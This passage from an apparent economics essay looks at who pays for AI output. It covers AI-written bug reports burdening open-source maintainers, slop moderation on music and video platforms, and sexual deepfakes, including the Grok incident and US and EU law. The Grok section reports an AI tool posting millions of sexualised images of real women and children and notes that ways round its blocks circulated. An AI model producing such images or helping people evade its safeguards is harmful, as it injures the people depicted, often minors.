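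The commons account also fits accurate reports less well. Baltes and colleagues count the verbosity of AI reports as slop because it adds work without helping the reader. Stenberg rejects that label for correct reports. Cutting every report to one clear page would save him some time, but he would still have to assess the reported flaws.

Projects have tried three kinds of response. The most drastic is to stop accepting outside submissions, as curl did in July, which works immediately. Others have gone further. In the archive of a mailing list for open-source mentors, Afroz and colleagues found a message about an organisation that had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and another about several Python groups taking the year off because of burnout. Shutting out strangers, or trusting them less, saves reviewing time this year but loses some of the newcomers who would be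 reviewing as maintainers in five years.

Written rules are a milder response. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allow AI assistance, 74% require a human to be involved and 51% require disclosure. The Linux kernel project asks for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool, and a person must still sign off and take responsibility. The Ghostty terminal project requires contributors to understand what they submit and penalises low-effort AI work.

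Disclosure rules depend on honesty, though. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, and about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention it. Baltes and colleagues sensibly want the same evidence from everyone, whatever tools they say they used. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 practitioners, the most popular measures did not depend on contributors' honesty: 73% said they would probably tighten automatic tests, and 71% that they would close suspicious submissions unread.

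The third response is to have AI do the checking. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request before a person decides on it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used the launch as a natural experiment in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* Reviews of pull requests from people became faster. But the number of pull requests jumped at first, presumably because instant feedback made submitting more attractive. Later, people sent fewer and automated accounts sent more, and the automated ones took longer to review and merge. Most of these accounts ran on fixed rules rather than AI models, so the result may not carry over to AI agents. Still, it suggests that faster checking can attract enough new submissions to use up the time saved.

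AI checking seems more promising for narrow tasks whose results a person can verify quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or testing whether a claimed bug occurs. Developers could build much of this into their coding tools. A tool could search for existing reports of a bug before it writes another, or run the project's tests before it opens a pull request. Baltes and colleagues also want tools to attach the log of the session that produced the code. These safeguards look cheap to build, but they would save time for maintainers, who rarely pay for the tool. In the inequality C < s × L, the losses L may be large, but the developer's share s is close to zero.

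GitHub is unusual because it sells Copilot, which helps write pull requests, and also hosts the projects that have to review them. If maintainers give up, GitHub loses too. Since June 2026 it has let projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Someone limited to two has a reason to choose their best two, which shifts part of the sorting back to the sender with almost no effort. The limit applies only to pull requests, so it does little for a project like curl, whose biggest problem is now a queue of accurate security reports.

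## Content moderation: platforms that bear the cost and platforms that profit

Some social networks are in much the same position as GitHub. Google, Meta and TikTok all build video generators and run the feeds where many of the videos end up. Other platforms, such as Wikipedia, only receive what other companies' models produce.

The platform usually pays for moderation first, but it may not bear the cost in the end. Suppose a music service spends €5 million a year on detecting AI songs. It can pass that cost on to listeners by raising its subscription price, or to musicians by paying them less. It can also buy cheaper software that makes more mistakes, which harms musicians whose genuine albums are wrongly removed. If it can do none of these, its shareholders pay. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately bears a cost, and the burden tends to fall on whoever has the fewest alternatives.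 A listener can easily switch from Deezer to Spotify, but a video maker with a million YouTube subscribers can't take them to another platform.

A platform that cares only about profit will remove a kind of content when

M + R < V

where M is the cost of finding and removing it, R is the revenue it brings in, and V is what the platform would lose by leaving it up, through departing users and advertisers or through fines. V doesn't include the losses of people who are harmed but stay.

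### Volunteers and small publishers

For a magazine or an encyclopedia, R is zero. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which pays writers by the word, closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, alongside 700 by people. The editors could use none of the 500 but still had to open them. The closure shifted part of the burden to honest writers, who had one fewer place to sell a story until the magazine reopened in March.

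The server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, shifted its moderation burden in a similar way. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Volunteer moderators had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. The new rule requires almost nothing from arXiv, but the author of a good survey now has to wait months for peer review.

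Wikipedia's editors have tried to reduce the work of checking AI-written articles. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an unreviewed AI-written article without the usual week of discussion if it has a telltale sign, such as invented references or a chatbot's reply to its user. Editors still have to read fluent articles with real references in full. Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of the new English articles created in August 2024 contained substantial AI-written text.

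### Music services and the shared pot

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the most detailed figures. AI tracks made up roughly 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all new music at the peak. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of listening, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

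The fraud works because a subscription service puts a share of its revenue into a pot and divides the pot largely by number of streams. Someone whose bots play his own songs takes money from the pot without adding any. If a fraction f of all streams is fake and nobody notices, every honest artist receives only 1 − f of what they should. At Deezer's upper figures, f is 3% × 85%, or about 2.6%, so a pot of €100 million would lose €2.6 million to AI tracks. Deezer would lose nothing directly, because it pays out the same total either way. By paying for detection and excluding fake streams from the count, Deezer takes on a cost that musicians would otherwise bear.

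AI tracks can account for at most about a third of this fraud, since Deezer found that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. But AI does make it easy to spread fake plays over many songs, and a billion plays of one unknown song would attract attention. Venable (2026), a law firm, describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to having bots stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. He collected more than $8 million, or roughly $40 a song at most, which is less than an hour in a recording studio costs.

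Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. It had detected 42 million by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), which also announces a switch for hiding AI tracks from search results. In July the company said it would start deleting AI tracks that had attracted fraudulent streams or that nobody had played for six months. The streaming service Tidal went further in late November and banned AI music, according to *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026).

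Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. If 90,000 human tracks arrive a day, that could mean up to nine wrong flags daily, or some 3,000 a year. Deezer reduces the number by labelling whole albums rather than single tracks. It recovers part of its costs by licensing the detector, which Billboard uses to identify AI songs in its charts. Services without a detector can therefore license one, which Clarkesworld could not do in 2023.

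Spotify removed 75 million tracks in a year. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) describes them all as AI-made, but Venable calls them spam tracks, so probably fewer than 75 million were AI-made. Sam Duboff, a Spotify executive, told reporters that AI had increased the amount of spam but had not brought entirely new tactics. He said a "big team" looks for new forms of abuse, but Spotify has not disclosed the team's cost.

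A bookshop that takes a cut of every sale has less reason to moderate strictly, because rejecting a book can lose it revenue. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day, which still allows one account to publish more than 1,000 books a year.

### YouTube and TikTok pay for slop

YouTube keeps 45% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos and pays the rest to the people who upload them. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular channels, 100 from each country, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Those channels had collected 63 billion views and were earning about $117 million a year, according to Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*, an article in the Hungarian magazine HWSW. If the $117 million is what uploaders received, YouTube's own share was about $96 million,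 or about 0.25% of its roughly $40 billion in advertising revenue in 2025. The estimate leaves out smaller channels and those that mix AI clips with other material, but it suggests that YouTube could give up channels that post only AI videos with little effect on its revenue.

YouTube has taken some steps in that direction. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them and began testing viewer surveys to identify slop. Since July 16, YouTube's payment rules have excluded channels that post near-identical videos from templates, and AI-generated personas who discuss health, finance or law. YouTube evidently believes that V is above zero. Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety there, gave a commercial reason for a related rule against emotionally manipulative videos, such as staged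 animal rescues. *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (TechRepublic, 2026) quotes him as saying that viewers who dislike such videos "don't want to come back to that channel, or maybe even the platform".

Uploaders bear most of the cost of these measures. Constantin reports complaints from people who make their own videos but never appear on camera, and whose channels resemble the automated ones. Excluding a channel from payment doesn't remove its videos, and since 2020 YouTube's terms have allowed it to show advertisements on them and keep all the money.

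On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated songs from its music subscription payouts. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, writes that this keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists. The exclusion needn't cost Google anything, because it changes how the money is divided between uploaders. An earlier opinion piece, Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, argued that subscription services have to protect a shared pool of money from AI tracks, while YouTube has much less reason to because it earns most of its money from advertising. The December change fits that argument because YouTube's music subscriptions do have a shared pool.

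*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) reports that TikTok pays eligible creators largely for popularity, and that they need at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days to qualify. Such a threshold favours anyone who can cheaply post many videos until one spreads. In November 2025 TikTok said it had labelled 1.3 billion AI-made videos, and it began testing a slider that lets users see fewer of them.

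### Meta and the scam advertisements

Meta has been the least apologetic of the large companies. Li and Banks cite a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, who said that the recommendation algorithm treats AI-made content like any other. Users who don't want it have to tell the algorithm so, video by video, and Li and Banks cite research suggesting that this often has little effect. Users therefore spend their own time sorting the content, and nobody measures how much.

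Scam advertisements show more directly how a platform can earn from harm, because the company that decides whether to show them is also paid for showing them. Meta projected that it would earn 10% of its 2024 revenue this way, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. According to the same documents, ads with clear signs of fraud were shown 15 billion times a day and brought Meta some $7 billion a year, or about $1,300 per million showings. Spam failed as a business when sending a million messages cost $80, but these advertisers kept coming back at the higher price.

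Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices. The surcharge may have driven some scammers away, but it earned Meta more from each one who stayed. In the first half of 2025, staff who vetted advertisers were not supposed to take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. One document put its income from the legally riskiest scam advertisements at $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost, so R was much larger than V in the inequality.

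Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, and denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed 134 million of them in 2025. The documents also included targets for reducing the 10% to about 6% by 2027. Stone may well be right that the estimate is too high, but even a tenth of it would be $1.6 billion a year. It is unknown how many of the advertisements involved AI. Cheaper videos, like those for the robes that never arrived, reduce the cost of starting such a campaign.

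### Do people want some of it?

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that slop keeps spreading because people want more content than humans can supply. Each person would enjoy some videos or songs that are too specialised for their audience to repay the cost of making them by hand, and AI removes most of that cost. They add that critics have been wrong about popular culture before. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed both Tin Pan Alley songs and the painter Norman Rockwell as kitsch, but Americans now treat the songs as classics, and Rockwell has his own museum.

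Some slop finds an audience. Li and Banks report that one AI-generated melodrama, about a ginger cat whose girlfriend leaves him for a rich white cat, had 186.5 million views. But spread alone is weak evidence of demand. Most of the listening to AI tracks on Deezer came from bots, although Deezer also reduces the number of real listeners by keeping those tracks out of recommendations. When a video costs almost nothing, it makes sense to upload a thousand in the hope that one succeeds, so people can keep uploading even if most of their videos fail.

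Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for Deezer, and 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, while 41% wanted to filter it out (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). An optional filter can serve both groups, which a ban can't, but it only works if someone pays for detection. Although 74% believed their playlists contained no such music, almost 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October brought at least one AI track with them. Either the music was good enough that they didn't mind, or nobody had told them it was AI-generated.

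### The information pollution model

Zhang and Zhang start from the opposite assumption, that low-quality content does harm. Their model has a single dominant platform, producers who choose between high-quality and low-quality content, and consumers who can pay to check an item's quality. They compare the results with what a planner maximising everyone's welfare would choose.

Producers combine AI with skilled labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they replace one with the other when prices change. Zhang and Zhang assume that it is above one for low-quality content and below one for high-quality content:

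σ_L > 1 > σ_H

Cheaper AI favours low-quality content in the model because AI replaces labour more easily there than in high-quality content. The simulations set the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour at 1.5 for low-quality content and 0.75 for high-quality content, and assume labour costs eight times as much as AI. If both inputs carry equal weight in production, a 10% fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by about 7.5% and that of high-quality content by about 3.8%.

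The platform moves first. It chooses how strictly to moderate, m, and how widely to show each kind of content, γ_H and γ_L, to maximise

profit = θρ[γ_H Q_H + γ_L(1 − m)Q_L] − C(m)

Here θ is the platform's share of revenue, ρ is the advertising income per unit shown, Q_H and Q_L are the amounts that producers supply, and C(m) is the cost of moderation. Producers then decide what to make, and consumers decide what to check. In this equation, moderation costs money and removes content that earns money, so the platform would choose not to moderate. Real platforms moderate because they fear losing users. The simulations include this risk, which corresponds to V, but the profit equation doesn't.

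The tax that Zhang and Zhang recommend would equal the harm that low-quality content does, which producers ignore. Provenance standards would make checking cheaper, since a consumer who checks an item also helps others and gets nothing for it. The platform's duty would be to weigh users' welfare along with its own profit. They tested several policies in a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, and these were some of the results:

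| Policy | Welfare | Pollution (0 to 1) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.05 | 0.774 | 0.312 |
| Tax | 78.68 | 0.663 | 0.323 |
| Subsidy for checking | 79.29 | 0.612 | 0.236 |
| Technical measures | 79.34 | 0.596 | 0.277 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.753 | 0.272 |

The joint policy produces the highest welfare, but the gain is only 2.3%, and pollution hardly falls. The simulated tax is also a poor substitute for the recommended one because it raises the platform's share of revenue, which reduces the share left for good and bad producers alike and leaves the money with the platform. Zhang and Zhang chose plausible parameters instead of estimating them from data, so the table illustrates their reasoning rather than forecasting results.

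The model treats AI as an input with a given price and leaves out the developer, so it can't show whether the developer or the platform should pay. It does suggest that a general charge on AI use would be poorly targeted. With the same figures, a 10% rise in the price of AI would raise the cost of slop by about 7% and the cost of good work by almost 4%.

### Does it help if one company owns both?

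A company that sells a video generator and runs a video platform should, in theory, care about the damage the generator does to the platform. If slop drove away 1% of YouTube's advertising revenue, Google would lose $400 million a year, as much as it would take in from selling 400 million ten-second AI clips. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, made managing slop a priority for 2026, and YouTube now labels AI videos automatically even when the uploader doesn't disclose the use of AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

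But Google bears the damage only on platforms it owns. Harry Chang made half of his supplement advertisement with Google's Veo 3 and posted it on TikTok, where Google loses nothing if viewers are annoyed. The steps YouTube has announced also apply to distribution and pay, so they don't stop Google from selling the generator. Google has built Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed, to make videos easier to produce.

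Meta and TikTok also own both AI generators and the platforms that distribute their output, but Meta has reached nearly the opposite conclusion from YouTube about what belongs in a feed. The chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X in the winter of 2025–26, even though Grok and X have the same owner. Common ownership seems to help prevent harm only when the people harmed are customers whose departure would cost the company more than the content earns. Someone who appears in a fake video may not have an account on the platform, in which case the company doesn't risk losing them as a customer.

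## Deepfakes: victims who have no contract with anyone

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. Making one takes a photograph of the person and a few words of instruction. The person shown is nearly always a woman or girl. She usually learns of it afterwards, if at all, and may never have had an account with the developer, the deployer or the platform.

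Other people harmed by AI output have some way to push back. curl's maintainers could close their inbox for a month, and a viewer who dislikes slop can leave YouTube. People can sometimes settle a harm by bargaining, as when a factory pays its neighbours to put up with noise. The subject of a deepfake can't bargain, because she doesn't know who will make the image or which of dozens of tools he will use. Her only precaution is to keep her face off the internet, which is often impossible. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that abusers used one girl's school yearbook and homecoming photos.

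Deepfake porn apps bring in little money per download. Euronews (2026) reports that people have downloaded them more than 705 million times. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, put the revenue from those downloads at $117 million, or about 17 cents each. Many of the apps also have harmless uses, so far fewer than 705 million downloads led to a fake nude.

Much of the harm from deepfakes doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. A girl's classmates can pass round a fake picture of her even if they know it's fake, so a watermark showing that AI made it does little to help her. A bank can refund a customer whom a cloned voice tricked into a transfer, but nobody can refund the girl's loss.

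### What removal leaves behind

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found the names of 50 MEPs, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image, still online | 8 |
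| A page with her name or portrait that links to an AI tool | 22 |
| Another active page under her name, raw material, or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content the researchers could not find | 37 |
| A search result for a website that has since been taken down | 26 |

The "one in six" therefore measures exposure, and only eight MEPs had a fake image that was still up. Some of the other results may come from sites that used a politician's name just to attract searches. But a takedown repairs little of the harm, as the last row shows. Anyone who searches for one of those 26 names can still learn that a pornographic site had a page about her, and no platform can delete the copies that visitors saved.

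Existing EU rules mostly leave it to the victim to find and report the images, Shultz and colleagues note. She has to keep searching, because a new copy can appear on another site at any time. The strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of the material is on small, often offshore sites.

### Hotlines, schools and police

When the image shows a child, several public bodies also have to spend time on it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports that American platforms must file about child sexual abuse material. It counted 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, 485,000 in the first half of 2025 and more than a million in all of 2025. But the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while screening training data for its models. Most of those files were not AI output, so the total is a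 poor measure of how many fakes people are making.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found more than 3,400 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before, and put about two-thirds of them in the most severe legal category. The count covers only material they have seen and assessed themselves. These fakes also take up police time, because officers have to establish whether a realistic picture shows a real child in danger.

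Schools face the same problem on a smaller scale, but more often. In a survey of 1,200 young Americans that the child-protection charity Thorn published in 2025, one in eight knew somebody who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, and one in 17 had been targeted themselves. Prosecutors said two teenage boys at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, made 347 fake images and videos of about 60 girls. The school had received a tip months before the police became involved, and its head and board president both lost their posts. Nobody adds up what such cases cost in counselling, lawyers and staff time, and the companies whose tools the pupils used pay none of it.

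### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In late December 2025 the group that owned both Grok and X added image editing to Grok. X users soon found that they could reply to somebody's photo and tell Grok to undress her. Grok posted the result in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. Users also asked for scenes of violence and humiliation, and some of the people in the photos were children.

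The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that some 23,000 of those appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the 23,000 as a minimum, but it is extrapolated from about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The New York Times used a narrower definition and a nine-day period and still arrived at 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Many of these showed women in bikinis or underwear rather than nude.

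Musk at first laughed at the pictures and praised the growth in X's user numbers, Harrison Dupré writes. India's government threatened X with legal consequences on January 2, and British and EU officials demanded explanations the following week. On January 9 X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network, though people could still use the separate Grok app for free. Paying customers are easier to trace, but they also bring in revenue, and the British prime minister's office complained that X had made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. On January 14 X said that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

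The restrictions helped but were incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician on Grok's website. Instructions for getting round the blocks were also circulating openly.

Legal consequences have come more slowly. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations in January, and French police searched X's Paris office in February. In March, in a case brought by the Dutch hotline Offlimits, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop undressing people in the Netherlands in images without their consent or pay €100,000 a day. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). On November 23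 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the group had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The Commission had still not decided its case on December 3, eleven months after the images appeared.

### What the group had to lose

X and the AI's developer had the same owner, so X could not blame an outside company, but this did little to restrain either of them. Most of the women in the pictures were not a source of income for X, and fewer users may have left in disgust than came to look.

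Grok's developer had also faced few consequences for skipping prevention. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a service with more than 80 million monthly users. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, required X to assess the risks of its service every year. None of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

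The eventual bill may be large. In its filing to sell shares to the public, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. Spread over three million images, that would be about €150 each, surely far more than blocking them would have cost. Either the group did not expect such a bill in December, or it thought the growth was worth the risk. By contrast, the threat of losing whole countries as markets led the group to change its policy twice within a fortnight.

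xAI is also trying to pass the cost on. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, and it has since sued other users. He deserves a large part of the blame, but a private individual is likely to be judgment-proof against claims on this scale. The terms of service can work against victims as well. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over fake images of her, the company countersued in Texas, arguing that as an X user she had agreed to bring any dispute there. In her case the contract with the company made it harder to claim.

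### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the main US federal law on intimate deepfakes. It regulates publication rather than the AI tools used to make the images. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or an AI forgery. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it.

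Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly host content from their users have had to let people report such images. They must delete an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can fine those that don't, but victims cannot sue under the Act. Civil-liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful pictures too, because 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint and the uploader has no right of appeal.

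An Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026 was apparently the first person convicted under the Act. According to prosecutors, he had used dozens of AI tools and models, so a refusal by any one developer would hardly have stopped him. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the platform rules took effect. In September it was asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline. Enforcement therefore also starts with the victim, who must find the image, report it to the platform, and then report the platform to the FTC.

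A 48-hour removal rule is better suited to images posted by one vindictive former boyfriend than to those posted by a tool like Grok. The removal duty did not yet apply in January, but if it had, Grok would have posted roughly 545,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours X had to act on a complaint, at the rate the campaign group estimated. The Act does not require a developer to refuse a request, and a site that shows a fake nude only to the customer who ordered it has probably not published anything. Such a site can keep selling fake nudes, even though customers who post them face prison.

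### The European ban on the tool

The EU intervenes earlier. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned the sale, supply and use in the EU of AI systems that make realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

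Under the recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier may not offer a system intended for such images. It may offer a general system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them only if the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. This requirement resembles negligence more than strict liability.

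A tool built for undressing people remains lawful if the people shown agree, but the supplier needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that the leading sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. He and a colleague tested ten of them with a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test was legal because it involved no identifiable person, and it doesn't prove that the sites would treat a real photo the same way. But a site that relies only on a checkbox can't tell the difference. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators test with real photos donated by volunteers.

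Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the first morning of the EU's ban. They had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth, which is subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but preparations for enforcing it were incomplete. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and in June one national regulator said the division of work was not yet settled. Austria had still not named a responsible authority when the ban began, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on interpreting the ban are a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027.

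### Tool makers and their suppliers

Offshore operators can ignore a fine more easily than they can do without a payment processor. Mantzarlis found that the sites depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. The Commission has used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and legally require payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

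California already has a law of this kind, AB 621. Since January 2026 it has presumed a company liable if it keeps supplying a deepfake pornography service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. Victims can claim up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The law puts little burden on honest suppliers, because a host only has to act on evidence, not inspect every customer in advance. But someone has to gather that evidence, probably the victim or a public prosecutor.

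A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026 prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photo of an identifiable person did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued in July on free-speech grounds. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after it was signed, but on October 2 a federal appeals court halted enforcement while the case continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI told the court its image tool has "rigorous protections".

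Masnick (2026), a critic of Grok who thinks that such apps and their users deserve social shunning, considers Minnesota's ban too broad, badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. As reported, the ban seems to depend on whether the tool allowed the image. The EU rule exempts consenting adults, medical uses and non-realistic art, and requires only reasonable safeguards for general tools. These limits would probably make a law like Minnesota's easier to defend, though American courts protect speech more strongly than European courts do.

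British law also covers the person who makes the deepfake. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools.

### A general model that a few people misuse

Suppose a popular image model receives 10,000 requests a day to undress a real person and blocks 99.9% of them. Ten fakes a day get through, or about 3,650 a year. Under the Take It Down Act, the developer owes nothing for these fakes. Users who publish them commit crimes, and the platforms that host them must remove them on request. The developer would also owe nothing if it blocked no requests, so the Act gives it no financial reason to improve the filter.

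The EU ban treats those two developers differently. One that blocks nothing faces a fine, while one whose filter matches the best available probably doesn't, as long as it responds to reports and closes the gaps that users find. The ten remaining victims a day then get nothing from the developer. At Minnesota's $500,000, the same ten would cost the developer $5 million a day if each image counted as a violation. A developer might respond by leaving the state, or by refusing all pictures of people in swimwear, which would make the product less useful to honest customers.

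For a general model run on the developer's own servers, the European rule seems more sensible. The developer can see the requests, and the law requires work that careful competitors already do. Much of the rule's effect depends on how strictly regulators define the state of the art, because a developer learns how good its filter must be only when somebody enforces the rule.

### A modified open-weight model at home

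Suppose a man downloads an open-weight image model, adds a small file that teaches it to draw nudes, and runs it on his own computer with photos of a colleague. The Take It Down Act does not apply until he publishes a picture or threatens to. If he posts one anonymously, the police have to trace him, though the platform still has to remove it.

The EU's general exemption for open-source software doesn't cover banned practices (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*). Whoever makes and distributes an add-on file for undressing people counts as a supplier and falls under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who only distributes the original model weights. Under the recitals, suppliers should foresee workarounds that need no "significant technical modification". A filter that users can switch off by editing a line of code, as they could in early releases of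 the image model Stable Diffusion, would presumably fail that standard. Retraining the model would presumably count as a significant modification, so its original developer would not be responsible for it.

Alexandersson reads the ban as applying to private individuals like the man himself. This is doubtful, because the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. British law clearly applies to him, but nobody is likely to find out while the pictures stay on his computer.

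Most users seem to prefer something easier than retraining a model. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, and at least two of them sent customers' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a site does the technical work for its customers, but it needs a host, visitors and a way to be paid, and the companies that supply these can cut it off. Suppliers can also cut off the trade in add-on files. In May 2025 Civitai, a large website for sharing image models and add-ons, banned those that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. People who had already downloaded the files could keep using them.

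## When it matters who is made to pay

The deepfake laws differ mainly in whom they hold responsible: the person who posts the image, the platform, the maker of the tool or its suppliers. In some markets, that choice has no effect on how much harm occurs, and the reasons help to identify the markets where it has a large effect.

### A rancher and a farmer

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. One steer destroys a ton a year, two destroy three tons and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3 a year, so he keeps it only if it earns over $3 more than its other costs.

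If the rancher isn't liable for crops his cattle destroy, the farmer will pay him up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three. The third steer therefore costs the rancher $3 whether he pays damages or gives up the farmer's payment, and he keeps the same number of cattle either way. Four steers would destroy $10 of crops a year, so a fence that costs $9 a year is worth building. The rancher pays for it if he is liable and the farmer pays if he is not, so the law affects only which of them is richer.

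This result needs three conditions. The law must be clear about whether the rancher is liable, because otherwise neither side knows who has to pay whom. Bargaining must cost next to nothing, and Galiani points out in *AI at Your Side* that this includes the cost of enforcing the deal. Both neighbours must also know how much damage each steer does, which the example assumes.

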